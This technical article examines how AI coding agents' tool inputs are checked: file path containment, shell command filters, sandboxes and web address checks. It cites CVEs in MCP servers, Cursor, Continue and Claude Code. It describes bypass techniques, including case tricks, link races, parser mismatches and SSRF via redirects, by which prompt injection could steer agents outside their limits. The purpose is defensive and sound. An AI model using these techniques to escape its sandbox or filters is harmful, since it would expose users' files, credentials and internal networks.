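Suppose the permitted root is `/work/app` and the agent asks for `/work/app-old/prices.csv`. A filter that compares text wrongly accepts the path because it starts with `/work/app`. A filter that compares path components rejects it, because the second component is `app-old` rather than `app`.

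Anthropic's filesystem server checked file paths by comparing text. NVD's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that the server could allow access to files outside a permitted directory if their path began with that directory's name. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* gives the example of a user who shares a folder called `data` and unintentionally shares `data-archived` too.

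In *EscapeRoute*, Beber describes reporting the flaw to Anthropic on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May and released a fix on 1 July. According to Miggo, a security company that analysed the patch, Anthropic replaced the text comparison with a new function that tests whether a path lies within the permitted directories. The official records differ on which of the older version numbers is safe. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) lists 0.6.3 and NVD lists 0.6.4, but both list release 2025.7.1 as safe.

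The same mistake occurs outside AI tools. The vulnerability database GCVE describes it in ipx, a web library, where the check failed if the permitted directory's name didn't end with a slash. Adding that slash before comparing text would also fix the example above, although the root directory itself would then need a separate rule.

### Links and files that do not exist yet

A link inside the root can point outside it. If `/work/app/manual` is a link to `/work/shared/manual`, its path passes the component comparison even though the file is elsewhere. Resolving the link first gives `/work/shared/manual`, which the filter refuses. An operator who wants the agent to read the manual can list its directory as a second root.

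Two other MCP file servers handled links incorrectly. GCVE's *GHSA-77JM-6QR9-XF3J* (2026) reports that filesystem-mcp 0.5.8 checked the path before resolving links, and the function that read the file followed them automatically. OSV's *GHSA-j893-m93w-jwjw* (2026) reports that fast-filesystem-mcp 3.4.0 did not resolve links at all.

New files complicate the check because some resolvers return an error when the file doesn't exist. If the agent tries to create `/work/app/reports/may.txt`, the filter can resolve and check the parent directory, `/work/app/reports`, and then add the file name.

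Anthropic's filesystem server used this method, but a mistake in its error handling undid the link check. In the example of the manual, the server would resolve the link, find that the target was outside the root and raise an error. Beber explains that the code for files that don't exist yet caught this error. The server therefore checked the directory containing the link, found it inside the root and approved the path. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53109* also attributes the flaw to error handling.

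NVD's *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* (2025) and OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025) both rate the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10. Release 2025.7.1 fixes both this flaw and the text comparison. A filter should fall back on the parent directory only when the error is that the file doesn't exist, and should refuse the call on any other error.

Checking the parent directory is not enough when the path is a link to a file outside the root that does not exist yet. Some resolvers report this link as a missing file, so the parent directory passes the check, and writing to the path then creates the file outside the root. The filter should therefore check whether the last component is itself a link before treating it as a new file.

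### Letter case and other spellings

The usual file systems on Windows and macOS ignore letter case, so `Notes.txt` and `notes.txt` name the same file, but on Linux they are normally two files. If the permitted root is `/work/app`, a case-sensitive filter on a Mac might wrongly refuse `/Work/App/notes.txt`, which is inside the root. Ignoring case on Linux is worse, because the filter could let the agent read `/work/App`, which could be a separate directory outside the root.

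Strict name matching makes a denylist easier to bypass. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, protects certain files that can control how a project runs. GCVE (2025) records that versions up to 1.6.23 checked the names of these files case-sensitively. On a file system that ignores case, a prompt injection could therefore get the agent to change a protected file by capitalising its name differently. Lakera, an AI security company, reports that Cursor 1.7 standardised paths and ignored case when comparing them.

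That repair didn't cover all the spellings Windows accepts. According to SentinelOne, Windows can also reach a file through a shortened name or a name with extra dots or spaces at the end, and Cursor versions up to 1.7.44 did not convert these to one form before checking. A filter would have to reproduce many such rules to check paths correctly from their text alone. It is safer to open the file, get the file's identity from the operating system, and compare it with the identities of the protected files.

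### Changes between the check and the opening

A path can pass every test and still lead to the wrong file if a directory changes before the tool opens it. Suppose the filter approves `/work/app/export/summary.txt`, and a build script then replaces the `export` directory with a link to `/work/shared/export`. When the tool opens the approved path, it reaches a file outside the root. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Web clients have a similar problem when a DNS answer changes between the check and the connection.

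Neil considers checking paths in advance sufficient if attackers have no access to the file system. That condition rarely holds for coding agents, which may run commands that create links, unpack archives that contain them, or have several tool calls running at once. An attacker who controls the agent through a prompt injection has the same access.

The Python library's documentation describes its link check as "point-in-time" and advises extra protection if files may change during the call. Among other measures, it suggests `O_NOFOLLOW`, an option that makes the system refuse to open a link. But the Linux manual page *openat2(2)* explains that this option affects only the last component of a path. In the example, the last component is an ordinary file, `summary.txt`, and the link is the directory before it, so `O_NOFOLLOW` would not help.

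### Opening files relative to a directory

The fix is to have the operating system enforce the limit while it opens the file. The Unix call `openat` takes a directory handle and a path. The handle refers to the directory itself rather than its name, so it still leads to the same directory if someone renames that directory or puts a link in its place.

Opening a path relative to a directory handle isn't enough to keep it inside that directory. According to Go's design proposal for safer file functions, plain `openat` permits absolute paths, parent references that leave the directory, and links to other places. A program can deal with this by opening the path one component at a time and checking each link it reaches.

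Linux can check a path and open the file in one call. `openat2`, available since Linux 5.6, accepts a flag named `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, which makes the call fail if any step of the path leaves the starting directory. In the example, the kernel would reach the new `export` link while opening the file, and the call would fail because the link leads out of the root. If something else is moving directories and the kernel can't verify that a parent reference stayed inside, the call returns an error and the program can try again.

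This protection causes some false refusals. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` refuses every link that stores an absolute path, even if its target lies inside the root. If the `latest` link stored the full path `/work/app/releases/12`, the agent couldn't use it. Another flag, `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT`, treats the root as the top of the file system, so the kernel would look for `/work/app/work/app/releases/12` and find nothing. Storing the link as `releases/12` works with both flags. A third flag refuses all links, but the manual warns that this can break working systems because users rely on links so widely.

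Support varies between systems and languages. FreeBSD 13 has an equivalent of `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. It replaced an earlier flag, which had a bug that made it "effectively insecure". On Linux, the standard C library has no function for `openat2`, so programs must make the system call directly.

Go has offered a more portable version since release 1.24, in February 2025. A program creates an `os.Root` for the permitted directory and opens files through it. Go uses `openat` and related calls on Unix, while on Windows it holds the root directory open so that nobody can rename or delete it. Neil recommends `os.Root` wherever code joins a fixed directory to an externally supplied file name. Opening a path with many components can take much longer this way.

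According to Go's source file (2024), `os.Root` doesn't block access to device files or bind mounts, which make a directory appear at a second location. Creating a bind mount requires administrator rights, so an ordinary agent can't normally use one to escape. On Unix, the functions that change a file's permissions, owner or timestamps also have a race condition. Hard links limit any check of this kind too, because they give one file two equal names, and the name inside the root isn't a redirect that the system could refuse to follow.

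Many tool servers need this protection but run on Node.js, whose file functions don't include the `openat` family. Anthropic's filesystem server is one of them. Even Go's `os.Root` is open to the race when it runs on Node.js, because it has to use the same functions. Miggo found that Anthropic's July 2025 patch also dealt with a link race. But without `openat`, a JavaScript server can probably only make this kind of race harder for an attacker to win, unless a separate component makes the system calls.

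### Restricting the whole process with Landlock

Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that restricts running processes, so it works with programs written in any language. A process lists the directory trees it may use and the actions allowed in each, such as reading or writing (Salaün, 2026). After it applies the list, it can add restrictions but never remove them, and any program it starts inherits them. If an operator starts the filesystem server under a Landlock rule that allows only `/work/app`, the server cannot access files in `/work/shared` through a link, even if its own path check allows it.

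`openat2` protects one file opening at a time, so a server can use a different root for each customer, but it doesn't restrict libraries elsewhere in the server that open files in the ordinary way. Landlock restricts those libraries too, but its limits apply to the whole process. A server with many customers would need a separate process for each, or both protections together. The process also needs access to its own program files, so Landlock usually has to allow more than the agent's single directory.

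The sample code in Salaün's guide continues without restrictions if the kernel doesn't support Landlock. Salaün recommends this best-effort approach because a developer may not know which kernel the user has. It makes sense when Landlock is only an extra protection. If the operator depends on Landlock to contain an agent, the server should not start without it.

### A limit that the Git server didn't enforce

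None of these methods helps if a server never checks the argument against its limit. Anthropic's Git server lets agents work with repositories, which are folders of files with their recorded history. An operator could start the server with the `--repository` option to restrict it to one repository. NVD's *CVE-2025-68145 Detail* reports that the server did not check whether the `repo_path` argument in later calls was inside that repository. If the operator had chosen `/work/app`, the agent could still name `/work/payroll`, and the server would work on that repository if its account had access.

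Before running any Git operation, the repaired server resolves the configured repository and the requested path, following links, and checks that the path is inside the repository. NVD lists the repaired release as 2025.12.17, but GitLab lists it as 2025.12.18, so the later release is safer. NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* covers a separate command flaw in the same server.

He and colleagues call the repository flaw critical and blame incomplete path normalisation. The official record rates it medium severity, at 6.4 out of 10, and describes a missing check, which is a simpler mistake. Better normalisation wouldn't have helped, since `/work/payroll` is already in standard form. An operator could have found the problem by requesting a harmless file in a second repository and seeing whether the server refused.

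### What containment cannot decide

A path can pass the containment check even if the agent should not read the file. Project directories often have configuration files that contain passwords or access keys. If the agent opens one while looking for the cause of an error, every check above accepts the path because it is inside the root. The file's contents then become part of the model's input, which usually goes to an outside company that runs the model.

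Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, address this with a program that replaces recognised secrets with made-up values of the same format and hides private parts of file paths before the text reaches the model. It restores the real values on the user's machine when a tool needs them. In tests with 852 planted credentials, none reached the model, whereas simpler replacement methods let 23.5% through.

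Agents completed far more tasks when the filter kept the shape of the text it hid. On 200 synthetic tasks, four models succeeded 89.5% to 100% of the time with SlotGuard, which keeps that shape, but only 2.5% of the time with a generic filter that replaced private text with plain labels. Xia and Park planted the secrets themselves, so real projects may contain kinds of secrets that SlotGuard misses. SlotGuard also doesn't check whether the agent should have opened the file at all.

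An operator can keep known secrets outside the root or deny the server's account permission to read them. A Landlock rule for `/work/app` can't exclude a single file in that directory, because it grants access to the whole tree. The operator would have to grant access to individual subdirectories instead, which works best if the secrets have their own directory.

Path checks also can't catch every mistaken overwrite. Landlock can make `/work/app/docs` read-only and leave `/work/app/reports` writable, but the agent needs to write to some files to do its job. If the user asks for May's sales report and the agent saves it over April's, both names are valid and both files are inside the root. Keeping earlier versions of each file makes that mistake reversible, but it doesn't help if the agent has read a password.

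## Checking shell commands

A shell command is harder to check than a query or a path because the shell rewrites the line before it starts any program. Each program then interprets its own arguments, so the same word can be a file name to one program and an instruction to another.

### What the shell does before anything runs

Suppose the shop's agent wants to combine the order files in the user's home directory. It writes this line for Bash, a widely used shell:

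```
cat $HOME/orders/*.txt | sort > all.txt
```

Bash first divides the line into words and operators. The operators here are `|` (a pipe), which feeds one program's output to the next, and `>`, which sends output to a file. Characters inside quotation marks don't act as operators or as breaks between words.

Bash then expands the command. It replaces `$HOME` with the variable's value, say `/home/shop`, and `*.txt` with the names of the files that match. If two files match, `cat` (which prints files) receives `/home/shop/orders/april.txt` and `/home/shop/orders/may.txt`. Bash also opens `all.txt` and erases its contents before `sort` starts.

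A line can also contain a command whose output becomes part of another command. This is called command substitution. In `echo $(pwd)`, Bash first runs `pwd`, which prints the current directory, then passes the result to `echo`, which prints it.

A filter receives the line before any of this has happened. Several harmless lines show how far the text can be from the result:

| Line | What `echo` receives |
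|---|---|
| `echo /home/shop` | `/home/shop` |
| `echo $HOME` | `/home/shop` |
| `echo ~` | `/home/shop` |
| `echo '$HOME'` | `$HOME` |

The first three lines print the same directory, but only one contains its name. The fourth differs from the second only in its single quotation marks, which turn off expansion. To predict what `echo $HOME` will print, a filter also needs the variable's value, which isn't in the line.

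### Running a program without a shell

A tool server can avoid the shell's rewriting by starting the program itself. The operating system then passes the list of arguments to the program unchanged. If a Python program runs the list `["echo", "$HOME"]`, the output is `$HOME`. If it passes the string `echo $HOME` to a shell instead, the output is `/home/shop`.

Passing a shell command's arguments as a list protects the command in roughly the same way that parameterising protects a query. CodeQL's *Shell command built from environment values* warns that quotes and spaces in an ordinary value such as a file path can change a command's meaning. For example, a folder name like `May orders` becomes two arguments when it is pasted into a command string without quotation marks, but stays a single argument when it is passed in a list.

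Some libraries accept commands only as lists. scitex-sh's *Source code for scitex_sh._security* shows a Python function that raises an error if it receives a command as a string. Pipes and redirects don't work in a list, so the error message includes instructions to connect the programs in Python instead.

That matters little for a tool with one job, such as listing a folder. But many coding agents have a general shell tool, for which the model writes the whole command line. Finisky's *How Claude Code Defends Against Bash Injection* explains that nobody could realistically write a separate adapter for each of thousands of command-line programs. A list also gives no protection if the program it starts is itself a shell. Running `["bash", "-c", "echo $HOME"]` prints the home directory's path because Bash expands `$HOME`.

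### Searching the line for patterns

The simplest filter for a general shell tool is a denylist of text patterns, which has the same faults as a keyword list for SQL. A rule against the letters `rm`, the name of the program that deletes files, would also block `npm run format`, a common command for tidying source code. A rule against `/home/shop` would miss `echo $HOME`, even when `$HOME` is set to that path.

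Longer patterns can go wrong too. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) tested a filter on 14 tool calls, and 13 got the intended decision. The other call was a command to delete a temporary test folder. The filter should have asked the user to approve it, but refused it outright. A rule against deleting the whole file system had matched the command by prefix, since every absolute path begins with a slash. This resembles the text comparison that confused `/work/app-old` with `/work/app`, except that here the mistake blocked something harmless. The test commands had familiar forms, so the score doesn't show how well the filter handles unusual ones.

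SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the security company Adversa AI surveyed eleven agents in June and found the command filters inadequate in all but one, Continue.

### Splitting the line into words

A tokeniser splits a line into words and operators, roughly as the shell does. A filter can then tell the program `rm` from the same letters inside `format`, and check every command in a chain. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* describes a lightweight version that extracts command names for the permission handler of its Copilot development kit. It splits a line at operators such as `|` and `&&` (which runs a second command if the first succeeds), but not inside quotation marks, so it treats `echo "salt && vinegar"` as one command.

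Tokenising a command doesn't expand its variables the way the shell does. Continue, an open-source coding agent, uses a tokeniser called shell-quote, which according to NVD's *CVE-2026-76072 Detail* turns `$HOME` into an empty word. Given `echo $HOME`, Continue's evaluator would receive `echo` followed by nothing, although the shell later supplies the directory. This is harmless with `echo`, but it means that a test for important directories can't recognise the home directory when it is written as `$HOME`.

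Continue first applies a policy to the whole tool. Continue's *Tool Permissions* lists three settings: allow, ask a person, or exclude, which hides the tool from the model. The evaluator then tokenises the command and rates its danger. It rates commands "disabled" if they match its list of critical operations, and Continue blocks these even if the policy allows the tool. It rates some other dangerous commands only "high risk", which doesn't block them.

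A high-risk rating is useful when a developer is there to look at the command. In an unattended run, only a "disabled" verdict stopped a command, according to NVD's record of 24 August 2026. The list behind this verdict omitted some important directories and destructive programs, so text planted in a web page or a project file could lead the agent to destroy the user's data. VulnCheck, the security company that supplied the record, rated the flaw 8.3 out of 10.

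According to Continue's documentation, the shell tool normally needs approval, and tools that need approval are unavailable in unattended runs. But NVD's record describes code that allowed the shell tool by default in such runs. The two may refer to different versions, so an operator should test which commands an unattended agent can run. The documentation also says that Continue's auto mode allows every tool and ignores any exclusions the operator has set.

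### Claude Code's syntax tree

The filter in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, parses a shell command line into a syntax tree. Finisky, who describes the filter from the program's code, reports that earlier versions relied on 23 pattern checks. The newer filter turns `npm test && git status` into a tree with two commands and extracts the argument lists `["npm", "test"]` and `["git", "status"]`. It compares these lists, rather than the original text, with the user's permissions.

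The filter has an allowlist of grammatical elements. If the parse tree contains anything else, the filter labels the line too complex and asks the user. When a new version of the parser recognises new shell syntax, the filter asks the user about any line that contains it until a developer adds that syntax to the list.

As with SQL, the parser and the interpreter can read the same input differently. The filter therefore first checks for constructions where its parser, Tree-sitter, is known to differ from the shell, and asks about those as well. Some involve invisible characters that one program treats as a space and the other doesn't. Others arise because Tree-sitter uses Bash grammar, while many Mac users have a different shell, Zsh. For example, `echo =ls` prints `=ls` in Bash, but in Zsh it prints the location of the `ls` program.

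A correct tree can still be misleading. Consider this line:

```
true || CITY=Cork; echo $CITY
```

The operator `||` runs the command after it only if the one before it fails. In `true || CITY=Cork; echo "$CITY"`, `true` always succeeds, so Bash skips the assignment, and `echo` prints a blank line if `CITY` had no earlier value. A filter that simply processed the commands from left to right would wrongly set `CITY` to "Cork". Claude Code avoids this mistake by not carrying variable values across `||`.

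Other commands run their arguments as code. The tree shows `eval "echo hello"` as a command with a text argument, but the shell runs that text. Claude Code has a list of about 20 such commands and, with a few safe exceptions, asks the user about them. It also asks the user when parsing takes too long, instead of falling back on the old pattern checks. Those checks still run alongside the new filter, and Claude Code logs any disagreement between the two.

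The code editor Zed reached a similar design through a series of changes. *Fix shell injection vulnerability in terminal tool permissions (#47807)* turned off automatic approval for any command the editor couldn't parse. *Fix shell quote bypass in terminal permission system (#48436)* then made the editor remove quotation marks before matching, so that quoted and unquoted spellings of an argument match the same rule. *Reject shell substitutions in terminal tool commands (#51689)* disallowed unresolved variables whenever the user's patterns apply to a command, because a pattern can't match an unknown value. This rule also rejects harmless commands such as `echo $HOME`.

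Asking the user for confirmation when a parse fails doesn't help if the parser misreads a command without reporting an error. OSV's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025) records a parsing error that let an untrusted command run without Claude Code's confirmation prompt. Some filters also fail open, meaning they let commands through when the check itself fails. CIRCL's *CWE-184*, a list of flaws caused by incomplete denylists, includes an August 2026 case in which Omnigent's shell parser failed open.

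### Allowed programs and their options

Once a filter has the argument lists, it can compare them with an allowlist. Suppose the line resolves into argument lists *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, and *A* is the set of permitted lists. The conservative rule is:

Run without asking if and only if the filter resolved the whole line and *a*ᵢ ∈ *A* for every *i* from 1 to *n*

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code requires every part of a compound command to have permission, either from the user's rules or from a built-in set of read-only commands such as `ls` and `cat`. A deny rule applies if it matches any part, including one inside a command substitution. Claude Code checks deny rules first, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule.

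Permitting programs by name alone is too coarse. `find` normally searches for files, but some of its options delete the files it finds or run other programs on them. Claude Code runs ordinary searches but asks the user before running one that includes such an option. It also runs `ps`, which lists active programs, but asks first when the options could make `ps` print environment variables, which often include access keys.

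A command can receive options that don't appear in its text. If a folder contains a file named `-l`, the shell expands `wc *` into a command that includes `-l`. On Linux, `wc` then treats that name as an option and prints only line counts. This matters little with `wc`, but `find`, `sort` and `git` have options that can write files or run programs. Claude Code therefore asks for permission when one of these commands contains an unquoted pattern.

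Permission to run `git commit` doesn't include permission to write its output to a file, so Claude Code checks the file after `>` against its rules for editing. It also asks for approval when a command line changes directory and then runs Git, because Git can execute scripts stored in the new directory.

Anthropic's Git server had a flaw of this type, separate from the missing repository check. Two of its tools, one for comparing versions and one for switching between them, passed Git a version name supplied by the model. `git diff main` compares the current files with the version called `main`. But if the supplied name is `--stat`, Git treats it as an option and prints a short summary of changes. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) reports that other options could make Git overwrite files, so the model could cause harm even though Git was the program the developers meant to run.

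The repaired server rejects any value that begins with a dash, then checks that the remaining values name real versions in the repository. Putting `--` before the value, the usual way to mark the end of a program's options, wouldn't have worked because `git diff` treats whatever follows `--` as a file name.

He and colleagues present this flaw as shell injection and conclude that such tools should avoid the shell. That is good advice in general, but it wouldn't have fixed this server. MITRE's official record of the flaw (2025) classifies it as argument injection, in which the program itself misreads a value as an option. Git would still treat `--stat` as an option if it received it through an argument list instead of a shell. He and colleagues also call the flaw critical, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) rates it medium, at 6.3 out of 10.

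Rules about command options work better in an allowlist than in a denylist. `git status` and `git -C . status` do the same thing, but a rule written for the first doesn't match the second. With an allow rule, the mismatch causes an unnecessary permission prompt, while with a deny rule, it may let the command run. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

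### The case against text filters, and a reply

The strongest objection to all these filters is that a line's effect depends on things outside the line, including variable values, file names, the current directory and the shell version. To predict the effect in every case, a filter would have to reproduce the shell and every program it can start.

A filter can't always tell from a shell command's text what the command will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever test command the project's configuration file specifies, and a coding agent may have just changed that file. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, shows that no general procedure can decide from a program's text how it will behave, so no filter can give a correct yes or no for every command.

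A conservative parser can approve a small set of commands that it fully resolves, such as `ls` and `git status`, and refuse the rest or pass them to a person. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the parser may refuse any number of harmless commands. Unknown variables aren't a problem either if the parser never approves a line that contains one.

This reply seems right, but it assumes that the parser is correct about the lines it accepts and that the programs are the ones their names suggest. The shell finds `ls` by searching the directories listed in the `PATH` variable, so a changed `PATH` could lead it to a different program. Claude Code asks about lines that set `PATH`, but an altered program could already be in place.

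The larger difficulty is that a coding agent spends much of its time running commands whose effects no parser can determine, such as builds, tests and scripts. If the user has to approve each one, they will probably start doing so without reading them. Claude Code lets the user save a permission to avoid repeated prompts, but a saved permission for `npm test` also covers tests added later. A conservative parser catches many mistakes and is a good way to let an agent look around a project without interruptions, but it can't make running the project's code safe.

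### Confining the command

A sandbox limits what a command can reach while it runs. The operating system enforces the limits on the shell and on every program the shell starts, so they apply however the command is written. If the sandbox lets the shop's agent write only in `/work/app`, a script three levels down in the test suite can't change `/home/shop`, even though no filter examined it. Anthropic points out that without a sandbox, an approved command can write anywhere the user's account can.

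Posit's *Permissions & Trust* describes a typical arrangement for a coding assistant. On a Mac, commands can write only to the project and a temporary folder, have no network access, and can't read the folders where users commonly keep keys. On Linux, the assistant makes the file system read-only outside the project, so commands can't damage files there, but they can still read a password file unless the operator hides it.

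Agent developers increasingly describe the sandbox as the security boundary and command rules as an extra. Docker says its strictest rule-based mode is "not a security boundary" and recommends sandbox mode for real isolation. When its sandbox is on, Claude Code by default stops asking for approval of most shell commands, though specific rules, such as one that requires approval for `git push`, still apply. This is sensible if the sandbox is tightly restricted, because an unchecked command can then do only limited damage.

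The sandbox may not cover everything the agent does. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* notes that the editor's sandbox still restricts shell commands after the user turns off approval prompts, but doesn't apply to every tool. The University of Vermont explains in its guidance on Claude Code that the sandbox's file limits don't govern the separate tool for reading files. An operator who wants to hide a file from the agent must therefore block it in the permission rules as well as in the sandbox.

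Even a complete sandbox permits any mistake within its limits. For example, a command can delete a day's unsaved work in the project folder, because the agent needs to write there. Aravind similarly points out that a shell can still run the wrong command inside a container, which isolates a program and its files from the rest of the machine.

With network access, a sandboxed command can do damage beyond the machine. It can send any file it can read to any address it can reach, and it can use any credentials it finds. If the shop gives its agent a key to the service that sends customer newsletters, a command could email every customer by mistake, and the operating system would register only an ordinary connection to a permitted address. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* treats files, credentials and network access as separate things to restrict, even inside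 a container.

One solution is to keep the real credential outside the sandbox. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, each session has its own virtual machine with limited network access and a narrowly scoped credential. A proxy outside the sandbox exchanges this credential for the user's real GitHub token, so commands inside never have access to the token and can't use it elsewhere. The session can push changes only to its current branch. The agent can still push a faulty change to that branch, which a reviewer or an automated test must then catch.

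## Checking web addresses

Checks on web addresses matter most for tools that fetch web pages, because these tools exist to contact addresses that someone else supplies.

One possible harm is SSRF. For example, the shop might keep its stock system at `stock.shop.example`, on an internal network that outsiders can't reach. If the page-fetching tool runs on that network and the model gives it this address, the tool can fetch the stock list and pass it to the agent. Many internal services don't require a password, because their owners assume that anyone who can reach them is allowed to use them.

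An address can also do harm by carrying data out. When the tool fetches `https://survey.example/answer?city=Cork`, the survey site receives the word "Cork" regardless of what it sends back. The model could put a customer's phone number there instead. A filter that blocks only internal addresses would allow the request, because the site is public.

### Seven steps before a fetch

In the web address (URL) `https://prices.supplier.example/may.csv`, `https` is the scheme, `prices.supplier.example` is the host and `/may.csv` is the path. The Domain Name System (DNS) converts the host name into one or more IP addresses, the numbers that computers use to connect. Before fetching the price list, the tool should:

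1. Parse the URL with the same parser as the web client.
2. Accept only `https` and, where necessary, `http`.
3. Compare the host with an allowlist.
4. Look up the host's IP addresses.
5. Refuse the URL if any of them is private, loopback or link-local.
6. Connect to an address that passed.
7. Return to step 1 with the new URL if the site sends a redirect.

Two parsers can find different hosts in the same URL. A URL may include a user name, so `https://clerk@shop.example/` leads to `shop.example`, but a crude filter that takes the first name after the slashes would check `clerk`. Even established parsers can differ, because browsers treat a backslash as a slash and some other programs don't. The safest approach is to parse the URL once and give the client the parsed result.

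Restricting the scheme matters because some clients also accept `file:` addresses, which could let a tool read files on its own machine without going through any path check. Model Context Protocol's security guidance, written for software that fetches login-related addresses, recommends HTTPS for production systems. Most of its advice also suits page-fetching tools. HTTPS requires the server to prove its name with a certificate. If `prices.supplier.example` starts resolving to an internal server, the connection fails because that server normally has no certificate for the name.

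The allowlist has to match whole parts of the host name. `oldsupplier.example` ends with `supplier.example` but may belong to someone else. Matching on the ending alone would accept it, just as matching on the beginning alone would accept `/work/app-old`. Each entry should also specify a port, because one host can run several services on different ports.

The tool checks the allowlist before the DNS lookup because the lookup can itself send data out. To look up `cork.survey.example`, the tool's DNS server may have to query the survey site's DNS server, which then receives the word "cork" even if the tool never connects to the site.

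### Addresses to refuse

The guidance lists these ranges:

| Kind | IPv4 | IPv6 | What the tool could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback | 127.0.0.0/8 | ::1 | other programs on its own machine |
| Private | 192.168.0.0/16, 172.16.0.0/12 and 10.0.0.0/8 | fc00::/7 | the internal network |
| Link-local | 169.254.0.0/16 | fe80::/10 | nearby devices and cloud metadata services |

Programs on a rented machine can get access keys from a cloud metadata service, so letting a page-fetching tool read that service is especially damaging.

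The number after the slash is the number of leading bits that all addresses in the range share. If *a* and *p* are IPv4 addresses written as 32-bit numbers, *a* lies in the range *p*/*k* when:

⌊*a* / 2³²⁻ᵏ⌋ = ⌊*p* / 2³²⁻ᵏ⌋

The range 172.16.0.0/12 runs from 172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255. A filter that refuses every address starting with "172." would block many public sites, while one that refuses only addresses starting with "172.16." would miss fifteen-sixteenths of the range.

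Comparing text also fails because an address can have several spellings. Browsers treat 3221225985 as another way to write 192.0.2.1, an address reserved for examples, and an IPv6 address can contain an IPv4 one. Model Context Protocol advises developers not to write their own address checks, because these often miss alternative spellings. *Safe Fetch MCP Server*, the documentation of a page-fetching tool, describes a simpler method. The tool checks the address after resolving it to standard form, and if an IPv6 address contains an IPv4 one, it checks that too.

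### A DNS answer that changes

A domain's owner chooses which IP address its name returns and can change the answer at any time. Suppose the filter looks up `prices.supplier.example` and gets a public address. The web client then looks the name up again to connect, but this time gets 192.168.1.20, the shop's stock system, so it connects to a machine that the filter never checked. Replacing the `export` directory with a link caused the same kind of race in the file system.

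To prevent this, the tool should look the name up once and make the client connect to the address that passed the check. Safe Fetch does this by replacing the client's lookup function. The client still needs the original name to check the certificate and to identify the requested site to the server.

Some tools check a host name without looking up its address. GitLab's *GHSA-mrvx-jmjw-vggc* (2026), an advisory of 19 June, describes a server for the search engine SearXNG that compared only the text of the host name with a list of private names and addresses. The advisory calls the flaw a "DNS rebinding bypass", but the DNS answer didn't have to change, because any unlisted name that always pointed to a private address would pass.

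### Redirects

A site can redirect a request to another URL, and many clients follow automatically. If the supplier's site redirected a request for `may.csv` to `stock.shop.example`, the client would fetch a page from the shop's internal network, although the filter had approved only the supplier's address. The tool should turn off automatic redirects and put each new URL through all seven steps.

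A URL filter can wrongly refuse a harmless site when the site redirects visitors from `supplier.example` to `www.supplier.example` and only the first name is on the allowlist. Adding the second name to the allowlist fixes this.

Tools that control a browser have more to check, because a page can load images and scripts from other hosts and open connections of its own. Camoufox MCP Server's *Privacy & Security* describes a browser tool that checks all of these as well as redirects. Its developers still call the protection "best-effort" unless the network also blocks internal addresses.

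### The Markdownify repair

The `webpage-to-markdown` tool that fetched the news page in the opening example belongs to a server called Markdownify. The server originally checked only that the URL wasn't empty, so a crafted prompt could make three of its tools fetch an address the attacker chose and return the response. GCVE (2025) records this flaw as CVE-2025-5276, published on 29 May 2025 with a severity of 7.4 out of 10.

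The repair added tests that the scheme was `http` or `https` and that the host was not a private IP address. Shi and colleagues report that a user then pointed out that these tests were minimal and had inherited the weaknesses of the project they came from. The researchers therefore call the repair a mitigation rather than a fix.

The repair covered step 2 and part of step 5. According to *markdownify mcp Report*, the server didn't look up host names or check redirects. It would therefore refuse `192.168.1.20` but accept `stock.shop.example`, even though both lead to the same machine.

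Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* (2025) lists these gaps as a second flaw, CVE-2025-65512, with no fixed version. The entry for the first flaw now lists only versions before 1.0.0 as affected, but Snyk's page for version 1.1.0 still lists the second flaw. An operator who read only the first entry could wrongly conclude that 1.1.0 was safe.

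Other page-fetching servers had address checks that didn't work. In the code Hou and colleagues reproduce from one of them, fetch-mcp, the test for private IP addresses receives the whole URL instead of the host, so it probably never matched anything.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026), published on 2 December, reports a flaw with a severity of 9.2 in mcp-fetch-server, which comes from the same GitHub account as Markdownify. The flaw is in the functions `validateUrl` and `validateResolvedIp`. The second name suggests that this server, unlike Markdownify, looked up the host, though its check was flawed. Version 1.2.0 fixes the flaw.

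### The October 2026 disclosures

Large organisations have made similar mistakes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations had repaired SSRF flaws in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported all five flaws, and many of the details come from his own account.

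A tool can have this problem even if the model supplies only part of an address. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) explains that Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases partly sanitised its inputs, but its web client didn't restrict redirects or check the IP address it was contacting. A crafted path could trigger a redirect on the intended site or replace the destination. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, and Google rated its severity at 8.0. According to Stanciuc, the fix added lists of permitted and blocked IP ranges and a guard against changing DNS answers.

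JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documentation. One checked the URL's domain against an allowlist, but the other fetched any URL it received. The bank had adapted the component from an AWS project that never fetched the caller's URL, so the bank must have introduced the flaw during the adaptation. The missing check would have been harder to overlook if both tools had shared one fetching function.

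Weaviate fixed its flaw by restricting certain settings to Google's own hosts. DINUM's server fetched URLs that came with the data on France's open-data platform, so a dangerous address could come from that data rather than from the user or the model. Mohiuddin also said that five US federal servers still had open findings, including one that handles veterans' claims.

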